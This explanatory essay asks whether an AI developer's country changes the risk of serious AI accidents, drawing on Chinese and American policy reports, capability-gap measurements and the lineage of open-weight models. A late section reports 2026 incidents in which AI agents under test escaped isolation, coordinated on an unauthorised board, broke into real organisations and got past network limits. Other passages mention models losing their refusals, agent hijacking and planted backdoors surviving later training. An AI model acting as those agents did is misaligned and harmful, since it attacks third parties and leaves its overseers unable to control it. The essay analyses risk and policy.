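# Does an AI developer's nationality change the risk of accidents?

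## What is meant by a developer's nationality and by accident risk

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable AI systems, and governments have begun to sort those systems by country of origin. American law requires the Secretary of Defense to remove from the department's systems any AI that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department unless the Secretary grants a waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws. For other companies with ties to a "covered nation", the Secretary only has to consider guidance to exclude their AI. The covered nations include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions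 in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

A ban like this can rest on fear of espionage, of dependence on a rival, or of accidents. The question here is whether the same system would be more likely to cause a serious accident if a company built it in Beijing rather than in San Francisco or Paris. Some writers think a developer's country does affect this risk, and most of their concern is about China. Others think American developers are at least as dangerous. A third group thinks the developer's country hardly matters, but rivalry between states does.

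A trained model is a file of numbers, and the same file, given the same inputs and tools, behaves the same way no matter who produced it. So a developer's nationality can affect the risk of accidents only by changing which system the developer builds, how thoroughly the developer tests it, who gets to use it, and what people do after an accident.

### What makes a developer Chinese or American

Section 1532 applies several tests of nationality at once. It names DeepSeek and also covers High Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. The wider category includes companies on two government watch lists, companies domiciled in a covered nation, and companies that such a nation owns, controls or influences. American rules on outbound investment use slightly different tests, which the legal-news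 publisher Mondaq summarises as place of incorporation, principal place of business, governing law, or direction and control. Presumably the drafters use several tests because any single one is easy to get around.

Some tests of a developer's nationality reveal more about accident risk than others. The location of the headquarters matters more than the place of incorporation, because officials can enter a headquarters, while incorporation is only paperwork. Ownership matters because an owner can order a release or hold one back. Governing law determines which model tests and incident reports a developer must provide. The nationality of the staff may affect skills and habits, but many researchers work outside their country of birth, and their work is governed mostly by local law. The place where the model runs determines who can monitor it and switch it off.

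A developer's nationality here means the country whose law and government have the most power over the organisation that trains the model. A government with that power can demand a safety test, conceal an incident or stop a launch. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on China's AI companies, explains that in China, for example, content restrictions and registration rules shape a developer's work from the collection of training data to the final adjustments of the model. It also mentions reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions.

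Google DeepMind is hard to classify under this definition because it is based in London but owned by Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Meinhardt and colleagues call it a U.S. developer, although a chart in the same brief labels some models "UK/US". British law covers its London staff and premises, but Alphabet controls the money, much of the computing power and the products through which the models reach users. On balance, Google DeepMind counts as American, though less clearly than a company in San Francisco does. A binding British law on training large models could make it count as British instead.

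Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Chinese developer even though its shares are now listed in Hong Kong. The firm grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Meinhardt and colleagues list Alibaba, Tencent and state entities among its backers. The listing brings outside shareholders and the exchange's disclosure rules, which might in time affect what the company reveals about failures, but the people who train its models remain under the same government. The American investment rules also count Hong Kong as part of China.

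The hardest case is a Chinese model that an American company has altered. This can happen because many Chinese developers release open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and run it on their own machines, where the original developer can't see or control what is done with it.

Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, did this with Composer 2, its model for writing software. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared base models on coding knowledge and running costs, and chose Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained that model further on text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many coding tasks and training strengthens the behavior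 that scores well. This stage changed all of the model's parameters. Cursor's staff also watched for unwanted behavior and added rewards to correct it, for instance when the model began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its Chinese base model, Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reported that the model runs on the infrastructure of Fireworks AI, another American firm. Composer 2 therefore has a developer headquartered in the United States, American hosting and mostly American computing, but a Chinese base model. Cursor left Kimi out of the launch announcement, so users had to find out about it themselves.

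A model's descent matters for accidents if faults from the first training survive the second. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, looked for traces of descent in Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. One of their two methods takes a behavioural fingerprint of each model from its responses to fixed inputs, then finds the 100 models with the most similar fingerprints in a catalogue of 1,159. Qwen models made up 14.9 percent of the catalogue, but 28.1 percent of the nearest neighbours of the Nemotron models built on Qwen. They made up only 3.9 percent of the nearest neighbours of the Nemotron models built on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta.

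Traces of the base model therefore remain after another company has retrained it and released it under its own name. This does not show that dangerous faults remain, because a fingerprint measures how similar models are, not whether they are safe. The work also comes from Cisco and a smaller firm, VAIL, which used their own tools. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deliberately planted hidden behaviours in a model and found that they could survive later training. Ordinary flaws that nobody planted may or may not be as persistent.

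The sensible convention is to treat Composer 2 as American, because an American organisation trained the final version and decided to release it, and to mention the Chinese base model when discussing faults it may have inherited. More such cases are likely. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Microsoft has been evaluating a version of DeepSeek V4, adapted and hosted on Microsoft's own cloud, as a cheaper model for one of its office agents. Even a clear assignment identifies only a country, and how much that reveals about any one company there is a separate question.

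### Accidents, misuse and political values

An accident here means serious harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. It includes loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Misuse is harm that a person or state deliberately causes with an AI system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described this division as the prevailing one in the field, but said it left out a good deal.

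Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was an accident because nobody intended a death, even though many people were to blame. The term therefore covers harm caused by recklessness and negligence as well as by bad luck.

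Some events have features of both misuse and accidents. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows them and deletes its user's files. This is misuse, because the attacker intended the harm. But the attack also exploited a gap in the developer's safety practice, and a developer that leaves such gaps may well leave others that can cause harm without an attacker.

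A separate claim, about political values, is that it would be bad for freedom or democracy if a certain country came to lead in AI. People often confuse this with the claim about accidents, but one can be true without the other. An AI system that never malfunctions would pose no accident risk, yet it would be a serious political danger in the hands of a government that wants to watch every citizen, because its reliability would make the surveillance more effective.

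Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argues that democracies must lead in AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He discusses "autonomy risks" (an AI system turning on people of its own accord) under one heading and "misuse for seizing power" under another, and he makes his case against a lead for the Chinese Communist Party under the second. He argues that China has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. His worry presupposes AI that obeys, since he adds that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out orders and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems would not.

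Amodei's argument about autonomy, by contrast, does not depend on China. He describes training AI systems as more an art than a science and reports that Anthropic's own models have already shown misaligned behaviour in tests. A reader could accept everything he writes about the Party and still believe that an American system is just as likely to escape its operators' control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, similarly argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States should lead because superintelligence would decide military power and should not be in a dictator's hands. His argument is also about who holds power, and it can be true whether or not Chinese laboratories are more careless than American ones.

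One argument for democratic leadership in AI does bear on accidents. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies will secure a commanding lead and so avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. If close races make developers careless, a wide lead could reduce accidents. But this effect depends on the size of the lead and would be the same if China were far ahead, so a further argument is needed for why the leader should be a democracy.

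The same confusion appears in an online debate titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking). Most of the replies weigh the moral records of the Chinese and American governments. One commenter argues that before asking what a nation's leaders would do with a superintelligence that follows their wishes, people should ask whether that nation's laboratories are likely to produce one that does. Another argues that censorship in China would keep the world from learning of early failures. Although arguments about censorship are often political, this one is about accidents, because a failure that stays secret can go on doing damage and can happen again elsewhere.

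### What accident risk consists of

It helps to split accident risk into factors, since the rival views turn out to be about different ones. The split used from here on is:

*expected accident harm = exposure × chance of failure given safety practice × harm once a failure has begun*

Exposure is how capable the systems are and how widely people use them. Capability counts as exposure because people give more capable systems weightier tasks and more access. It also affects how much damage a failure does, but counting it only under exposure avoids counting it twice. The middle factor is the chance that a given use ends in a serious failure, which depends on the developer's testing, safeguards and security, and on whether somebody has the authority to stop. The last factor depends on how soon anyone notices the failure, whether they disclose it, and how well they respond.

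Anyone who claims that one country's AI developers are more dangerous than another's should specify whether they mean failures per task, the number of failures or total harm, because these can rank developers differently. Suppose developer A's systems carry out a billion tasks a year and fail seriously once in 100 million, while developer B's carry out 50 million and fail once in 10 million. B's systems are ten times as likely to fail on a given task but fail half as many times a year, five against ten. If B's failures also stay hidden and each does three times as much damage as one of A's, B causes more harm in total, 15 units against 10.

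Multiplying the three factors is a simplification. A full estimate would do this for each kind of accident and add up the results, and a rare catastrophe could outweigh all the rest. The factors are also not independent, since open weights affect several of them at once. Open weights increase exposure, including in other countries. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a growing number of Americans were adopting Chinese models, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to them to cut costs. Meinhardt and colleagues report that between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 percent. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since nobody can count the copies running on private machines. A faulty model with open weights is impossible to recall,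 but outsiders can inspect it, which may reveal faults sooner.

People who think AI from authoritarian states is more accident-prone point to the second and third factors, thinner safety practice before a failure and concealment after it. Those who think American developers are at least as dangerous can start with exposure. If American companies have the most capable systems and the most users, they could cause more total harm even with equal care, and any lapse in their safety practice would add to it. Those who blame rivalry are mainly concerned with the second factor, because competitors in any country cut testing short. Rivalry also affects exposure, since a company in a hurry releases sooner. On this view, swapping the developers' countries without changing the race would leave the expected harm about the same.

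## The case that AI built in authoritarian states is more accident-prone

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that the danger of AI accidents is greater in China than anywhere else. Both were researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They begin with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War, which happened at a power station while the superpowers were preoccupied with weapons. They fear that military rivalry over AI will similarly distract people from accidents. The accidents they have in mind do not require superhuman AI. One example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices.

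The case for singling out China rests on four claims: the public is optimistic about AI, the state suppresses the memory of disasters, a country trying to catch up accepts more risk than the country in the lead, and officials hide bad news from their superiors. A democracy can also be optimistic about AI and eager to catch up, but censorship and officials' fear of their superiors are much more typical of autocracies. A claim about authoritarian states in general therefore depends mostly on those two.

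### Public optimism about AI

Drexel and Kelley point to a survey in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Such optimism would make failures more likely, because a public that sees little danger puts little pressure on developers to be careful. It would also expose more people to those failures, because enthusiasts adopt AI sooner and for more tasks.

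The figures come from Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022), a poll of about 19,000 adults in 28 countries, conducted a year before ChatGPT appeared. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 78 percent of the Chinese respondents agreed. People could count lost jobs or lost privacy as drawbacks, so their answers are a poor measure of how likely they thought accidents were. The Chinese respondents were also more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole, whereas the American sample was representative. Better-educated and richer people in the survey trusted AI companies more, so 78 percent is probably too high for China, but this can't explain all of the 43-point gap between the two countries.

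Drexel and Kelley attribute Chinese optimism about AI to censorship, arguing that people who never hear about disasters see no reason to worry. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous, and that she was concerned about its causes, such as a loose safety culture and suppressed memories of disaster. But the survey results fit another explanation better, since Ipsos found that the main divide was between richer and poorer countries. Respondents in India and all six Latin American countries surveyed, including Brazil and Argentina, had hopes for AI close to those of Chinese respondents, though none of these countries has censorship like China's.

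Optimism has since risen in China and elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses later Ipsos data, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points in China between 2022 and 2025, which would bring it to about 87 percent. It rose by 10 points in France and 12 in Germany. The average across all countries in the 2025 survey was 59 percent. Yet a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found more people concerned than excited about AI, so evidently many people expect AI to be useful and also worry about it.

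None of these polls measures how carefully anyone tests a model. The closest evidence is a 2024 Pew study, cited by Stanford HAI, that compared American AI experts with the American public. Among the experts, 73 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 percent. The American public's pessimism is therefore a poor guide to the views of the people who build the systems. Drexel and Kelley themselves mention surveys suggesting that engineers in American laboratories are, if anything, more safety-conscious than the public. If American engineers can expect great benefits from AI and still test it carefully, the Chinese public's optimism is weak evidence that Chinese engineers are careless.

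Optimism probably has more effect on users. Half of users in China do not check AI's work, according to Ipsos' *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026). In another survey, cited by Stanford HAI, more than 80 percent of employees in China said they regularly used AI at work, compared with 58 percent worldwide. Frequent use with little checking makes a model's mistakes more likely to do harm. But this risk depends on the user's country. Workers in the same Chinese office would probably check an American model just as little, so the habit makes Chinese developers' models more accident-prone only to the extent that their customers are mostly in China.

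### Censorship and the memory of disasters

Drexel and Kelley argue that in the United States, a bad accident draws news coverage, which angers the public and leads to stricter rules. They cite Ohio, where legislators were working on new safety regulations after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023. In China, they argue, the state stops this process by restricting the coverage. Even when a scandal did become public, as after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, they say the promised reforms achieved little. They call the result "disaster amnesia". Business owners who don't expect to be held accountable take more risks, so this premise concerns the likelihood of failures, especially repeats of earlier ones.

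Engineers can still learn from an accident under censorship, since a regulator can investigate it in secret and order every company to fix the fault. Secrecy does more damage when companies have to learn from one another, because a fault that one company finds and hides may remain in its competitors' products. A regulator who faces no public anger also has less reason to confront a company with political connections.

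Outsiders can often test AI products, unlike railways, whatever Chinese newspapers are allowed to print. *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler's CNAS report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, describes how several Chinese companies' models largely stopped refusing dangerous questions about biology when the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On one standard set of such questions, the refusal rate fell from 98 to 6 percent for Tencent's models and from 96 to 7 percent for ByteDance's. The rates recovered after public tests revealed the drop.

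Remler concludes that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores instead of building safety in from the start. He may be right, but the developers did learn of a fault and correct it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures in China are always forgotten. However, outside testing of this kind catches only faults that a tester can reproduce. If an AI system failed inside a Chinese hospital or power grid, censors could still hide the failure from everyone who might learn from it.

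### The challenger's appetite for risk

Drexel and Kelley argue that in contests between great powers, the challenger usually accepts much more risk than the established leader. China aims to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley say its government puts tens of billions of dollars a year into the industry. They also quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, as saying that Beijing tolerates AI risks that would frighten American politicians. This tolerance for risk would raise both the chance of failure and exposure.

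This is the weakest of their four reasons. They assert the general pattern in a sentence and support it mainly with Chinese history, including the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous drive to industrialise, and the one-child policy. Of these two, only the Great Leap Forward was an attempt to catch up, and neither is much evidence of how a challenger handles a technology it is still developing. The premise also has little to do with autocracy. A democracy that fell behind would have the same motive to hurry, and if Chinese developers took the lead, the argument would apply to the Americans instead.

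Being behind can also make a country safer. Remler estimates that Chinese systems have trailed the American frontier by roughly 3 to 12 months over the past two years, which gives their developers some time to see what goes wrong elsewhere. But Drexel and Kelley argue that a developer can steal or copy an advanced model and alter it, perhaps removing its safety features. Copying can give a developer a capability without the experience of building it. Remler reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all complained about rivals training on their models' outputs, and that the complaints named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

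Some recent evidence suggests that the Chinese government is being cautious. According to The Wire China (2026), Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. A government that cared only about catching up would probably not consider this. But the motive may be secrecy or political control, and if the companies stopped releasing their weights, foreign researchers would find it harder to detect faults.

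### Officials who hide bad news

The argument about officials is stronger, and it concerns how much harm a failure does once it has begun. Drexel and Kelley describe a local official who notices the first signs of trouble but keeps quiet because reporting them could end his career. His superiors therefore act late, when the problem is larger and there is more to hide. Their examples include the SARS outbreak of 2002, which the government covered up for about four months, and the early weeks of COVID-19, when seven million people left Wuhan before Beijing acknowledged that the virus spread between humans.

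Whistleblowers could get around such officials, but Kelley told Webster that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections". The authorities harassed and detained doctors who raised the alarm about COVID-19. Whistleblowers also rarely manage to inform the public. Many people who consider speaking out presumably stay silent, because they would risk a lot personally with little prospect of doing any good.

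Even mild reluctance matters when a warning has to pass through many people. If it must go through five people to reach someone who can act, it arrives 59 percent of the time when each has a 90 percent chance of passing it on, but only 8 percent of the time when each has a 60 percent chance. Delay also increases the harm. If the damage doubles every week, a four-week delay makes it sixteen times as large. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same initial fault could cause far more harm in a country where people are afraid to report it.

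The argument applies only to accidents that unfold slowly enough for a warning to help. In the flash crash, prices collapsed within minutes, before any official could have covered it up. The argument applies better to a coding model that puts the same flaw into thousands of programs, or to an AI agent that escapes its operators' control and copies itself between servers over several days.

It is also unclear how well the history of epidemics applies to AI companies, which have customers and outside testers who can notice failures. According to Remler, Chinese organisations must report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly, which he thinks helps Chinese intelligence. The rule has mixed effects on accident risk. If companies comply, the authorities may hear about a flaw early, but other users of the software hear about it later. Foreign users would then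 depend on the authorities to warn them, and the precedent of COVID-19 is discouraging.

### What Drexel and Kelley concede

Drexel and Kelley accept that AI disasters could happen anywhere, and that the United States in particular runs a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new capabilities. They acknowledge that China's pursuit of AI has not yet produced a crisis, so their argument is a forecast based on other kinds of disaster.

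Drexel and Kelley in effect grant that the United States has greater exposure, but they expect a higher chance of failure and a worse aftermath in China. Whether China's total risk is greater depends on the sizes of these differences. If American systems had three times the exposure of Chinese ones, China's total risk would be greater only if its chance of failure multiplied by the severity of the aftermath were more than three times the American figure. Drexel and Kelley do not estimate any of these quantities. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that an accident that starts in China is likely to grow larger than it would in a country with a free press.

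Drexel nevertheless restated the broader claim a year later in a CNAS report with Caleb Withers (2024), which described an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". They blamed China's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents. Public optimism was no longer among the main reasons.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's 2023 essay among the arms-race arguments that people use to justify abandoning established safety limits. This is unfair to Drexel and Kelley, who urged American companies and the American government to strengthen their own safety work and proposed global safety standards and contingency plans for failures at laboratories around the world. Still, someone who remembers only the essay's claim that Chinese AI is dangerous could easily conclude that American developers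 should hurry.

### Rules made for political control

One objection is that China has been quicker than the United States to regulate AI. Drexel and Kelley reply that much of this regulation is meant only to keep companies obedient to the government and able to compete with Western ones. Remler agrees that its purpose is political control, but he notes that developers must register public-facing AI products, supply documentation and pass a security assessment before launch, and that technical standards turn the government's demands into mandatory tests.

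A rule made for political control can still force a developer to test its models. A company that has to satisfy a censor needs people who can examine a model, records of the results and a manager with authority to delay the launch. It can also use them to find other faults. A ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power also has its own reason to fear an AI system that ignores its operators.

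How much this helps depends on what the tests cover. A model can give approved answers about politics without anyone checking how it behaves when it can delete files or operate machinery. Remler notes that Chinese rules nominally require safeguards against biological risks, but says no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for those risks.

Political control may even create faults. Remler cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the party probably considers sensitive. Political training is a plausible cause, but the finding does not prove it, and there is no sign that anyone intended the flaws. If it is the cause, and other models have the same problem, autocracy would be making accidents more likely in an unusually direct way.

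### Accidents among the risks of the party-state

Remler, who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department, bases his wider argument on the nature of the Chinese Communist Party. The party accepts no independent centres of power, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Any company can therefore become an instrument of the state, and he expects the AI it builds to serve the party's interests at home and abroad. He divides the resulting risks into six categories, which the last column of the table below classifies as accidents, misuse or other dangers.

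| Category | What it covers | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Military modernisation | AI in Chinese weapons, command systems and cyber operations | Misuse by a state |
| Proxy empowerment | Other states and armed groups using Chinese models with weak safeguards | Misuse |
| Information control | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Misuse by a state |
| Systemic presence | Chinese models abroad that expose data or spread the party's views | Espionage and political influence |
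| Industrial dominance | AI that strengthens Chinese industry | Economic rivalry |
| Economic leverage | Foreign governments and businesses that come to rely on Chinese AI | Dependence |

Some of the evidence in the six categories is about accidents, although none of the categories is. The clearest case is Remler's worry that well-meaning biological research with AI could go wrong under poor oversight. He connects this to China's biosafety record and to the view of several American agencies that COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory incident. Insecure code also counts as an accident if nobody planted the flaws.

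Other evidence is about misuse but is also relevant to safety practice. The Chinese models that stopped refusing dangerous biology questions would cause serious harm mainly if someone used the answers maliciously. But the companies presumably did not intend the models to stop refusing, and better testing would have caught it. Agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, is a similar case, and Remler says DeepSeek's models are far more vulnerable to it than American ones.

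Remler says much less about loss of control. He writes that uncontrolled autonomous behaviour "may not be unique to Chinese systems" and leaves it to other researchers, except where weak safeguards make it worse. His claim that the most significant risks come from the political system therefore gives little reason to think that Chinese AI is more likely than American AI to escape its operators' control.

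Remler also argues that governments should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, rather than focusing on how it compares with American AI. This makes sense for defence, since a Chinese system that can carry out cyberattacks endangers Americans however good their own systems are. But deciding whether Chinese AI is more accident-prone requires a comparison, and there is little evidence for one because, as he complains, many of the most rigorous Western evaluations leave out Chinese models. Those models may be worse than anyone has shown, but the lack of tests is not evidence that they are.

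The right remedy also depends on the kind of risk. In a CNAS commentary (2026) that August, Remler opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their dangers, and urged the United States to "go on offense against China's AI developers". Weakening those companies could reduce their military value and slow the spread of their models. It could also make accidents more likely, because a developer short of money and computing power may cut back on testing, and one that the United States is trying to weaken has less reason to warn Americans when it finds a fault.

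## The case that American developers are as dangerous or more so

Drexel and Kelley concede that America's lead in AI puts it at high risk of damaging failures, and their opponents can build a whole case on that concession. A weak system can't do much damage, however careless its developer is, so the worst accidents will probably involve the most capable systems, and most of those are American. If the American government also restrains its developers less than the Chinese government does, the American risk is higher still.

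### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Two government bodies have measured the gap for particular models. One is the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the other is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They look for the American model whose results come closest to those of a Chinese model, then count the months between the two releases. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and Z.ai's newer model followed in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Hacking skills are the only subject of UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

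| Tester | Chinese model | Skills tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |

UK AISI set out to compare open-weight models with closed ones, but both open models it tested are Chinese and the closed models it compared them with are American. For most of 2025 it measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months, which Chinese models have since narrowed.

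By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. In CAISI's scoring, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

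The gap varies a lot between tasks. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 did equally well on one mathematics competition, but DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent at rewriting software tools in another programming language. An agent that works alone for hours is more likely to cause a serious accident than a model that solves maths problems, so the larger gap is probably the relevant one.

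Estimates from the autumn of 2026 disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on an index that combines a wider range of tests. It estimated that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

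These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a few points on a test where both models score above 80 may still represent months of work. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. A gap of roughly four to nine months fits most of the evidence.

### From a capability gap to a difference in risk

How much a gap of this size matters depends on how fast the danger grows with capability, which nobody knows. Suppose the harm that a frontier system could do by accident doubled every four months. An eight-month gap would then make American systems four times as dangerous as Chinese ones at any given date, and a four-month gap would make them twice as dangerous. Suppose also that concealment and less thorough testing tripled the expected harm from a Chinese system of the same capability. American systems would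 still be more dangerous with an eight-month gap, but Chinese systems would be more dangerous with a four-month gap. The ranking could therefore depend on which of the above estimates of the gap is right.

American developers also have more users. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a group that works on AI risk. The United States also has about 16 times China's computing power for AI, according to the episode, which presumably lets American companies run many more agents at once. These figures leave out private copies of Chinese open-weight models, so they overstate the difference somewhat.

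Chinese developers' lag behind American ones delays the danger from Chinese systems but doesn't remove it. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos within months. It calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns. A Chinese developer that reached that level with weaker safety practices could be more likely to have the kind of accident that American developers risk today, unless it had learned from theirs. American developers would by then have more capable systems with new dangers, so they would still be the most likely source of accidents that only the newest systems can cause. Older kinds of accident might become more common in China.

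### Break-ins by American companies' agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to American developers broke into real organisations. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to a technical report it released that August.

The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

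On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that some of the tests dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Later in September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the company's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India instead attributed it to an event on 20 September, when an agent got past the network restrictions on a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

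The Hugging Face attack counts as a loss of control because OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended, so it could hardly have stopped them. The attack happened during a test that involved no customers, so a developer can cause this kind of accident before it releases anything. The risk depends much more on how skilled the agents are and what they can access than on the number of users.

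Two independent rankings, one by a Chinese organisation, rate OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards as the strongest of any developers, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that Anthropic sponsors. One of the rankings is based on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. But resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that a developer can keep an agent inside a test environment after telling it to practise hacking.

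A developer in any country can misconfigure a test. The mistake leads to a break-in only if the model is skilled enough, and until recently most Chinese models probably were not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier than Kimi K3, reached step 11.

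Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its first foothold, so the test was easier than a real break-in. Still, if a Chinese developer made Anthropic's mistake with a model like Kimi K3, its agent might now break into a poorly defended company's network.

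### What the known incidents leave out

All of these break-ins involve American developers, but a simple count of them would be misleading:

*known incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that become public*

If Chinese developers had had ten incidents, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 35 percent chance that outsiders had heard of none of them. If each had a 50 percent chance, that chance would fall to about one in a thousand. So an absence of known Chinese incidents would be reassuring only if Chinese companies and officials were fairly open about failures.

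Chinese developers are probably less open than American ones. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood all published reports on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks. Z.ai published no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. This gives outsiders less information, though leaving out test results is not the same as hiding an accident. The censorship and fear of superiors that Drexel and Kelley describe would make disclosure even rarer.

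Foreigners also follow China less closely than the Chinese follow America. The Cognitive Revolution describes a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent summarise the American safety debate every day. Yet the podcast's staff found no English-language coverage of the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, one of China's best. An accident reported only in Chinese could easily be missing from a Western list of incidents.

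But victims can also disclose an attack. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A foreign business could likewise announce a break-in by a Chinese company's agents, although it might never learn who was responsible. The lack of such reports from abroad is therefore some evidence that Chinese companies' agents rarely attack foreign targets. It is almost no evidence about break-ins inside China, or about accidents that stay within a company's own network.

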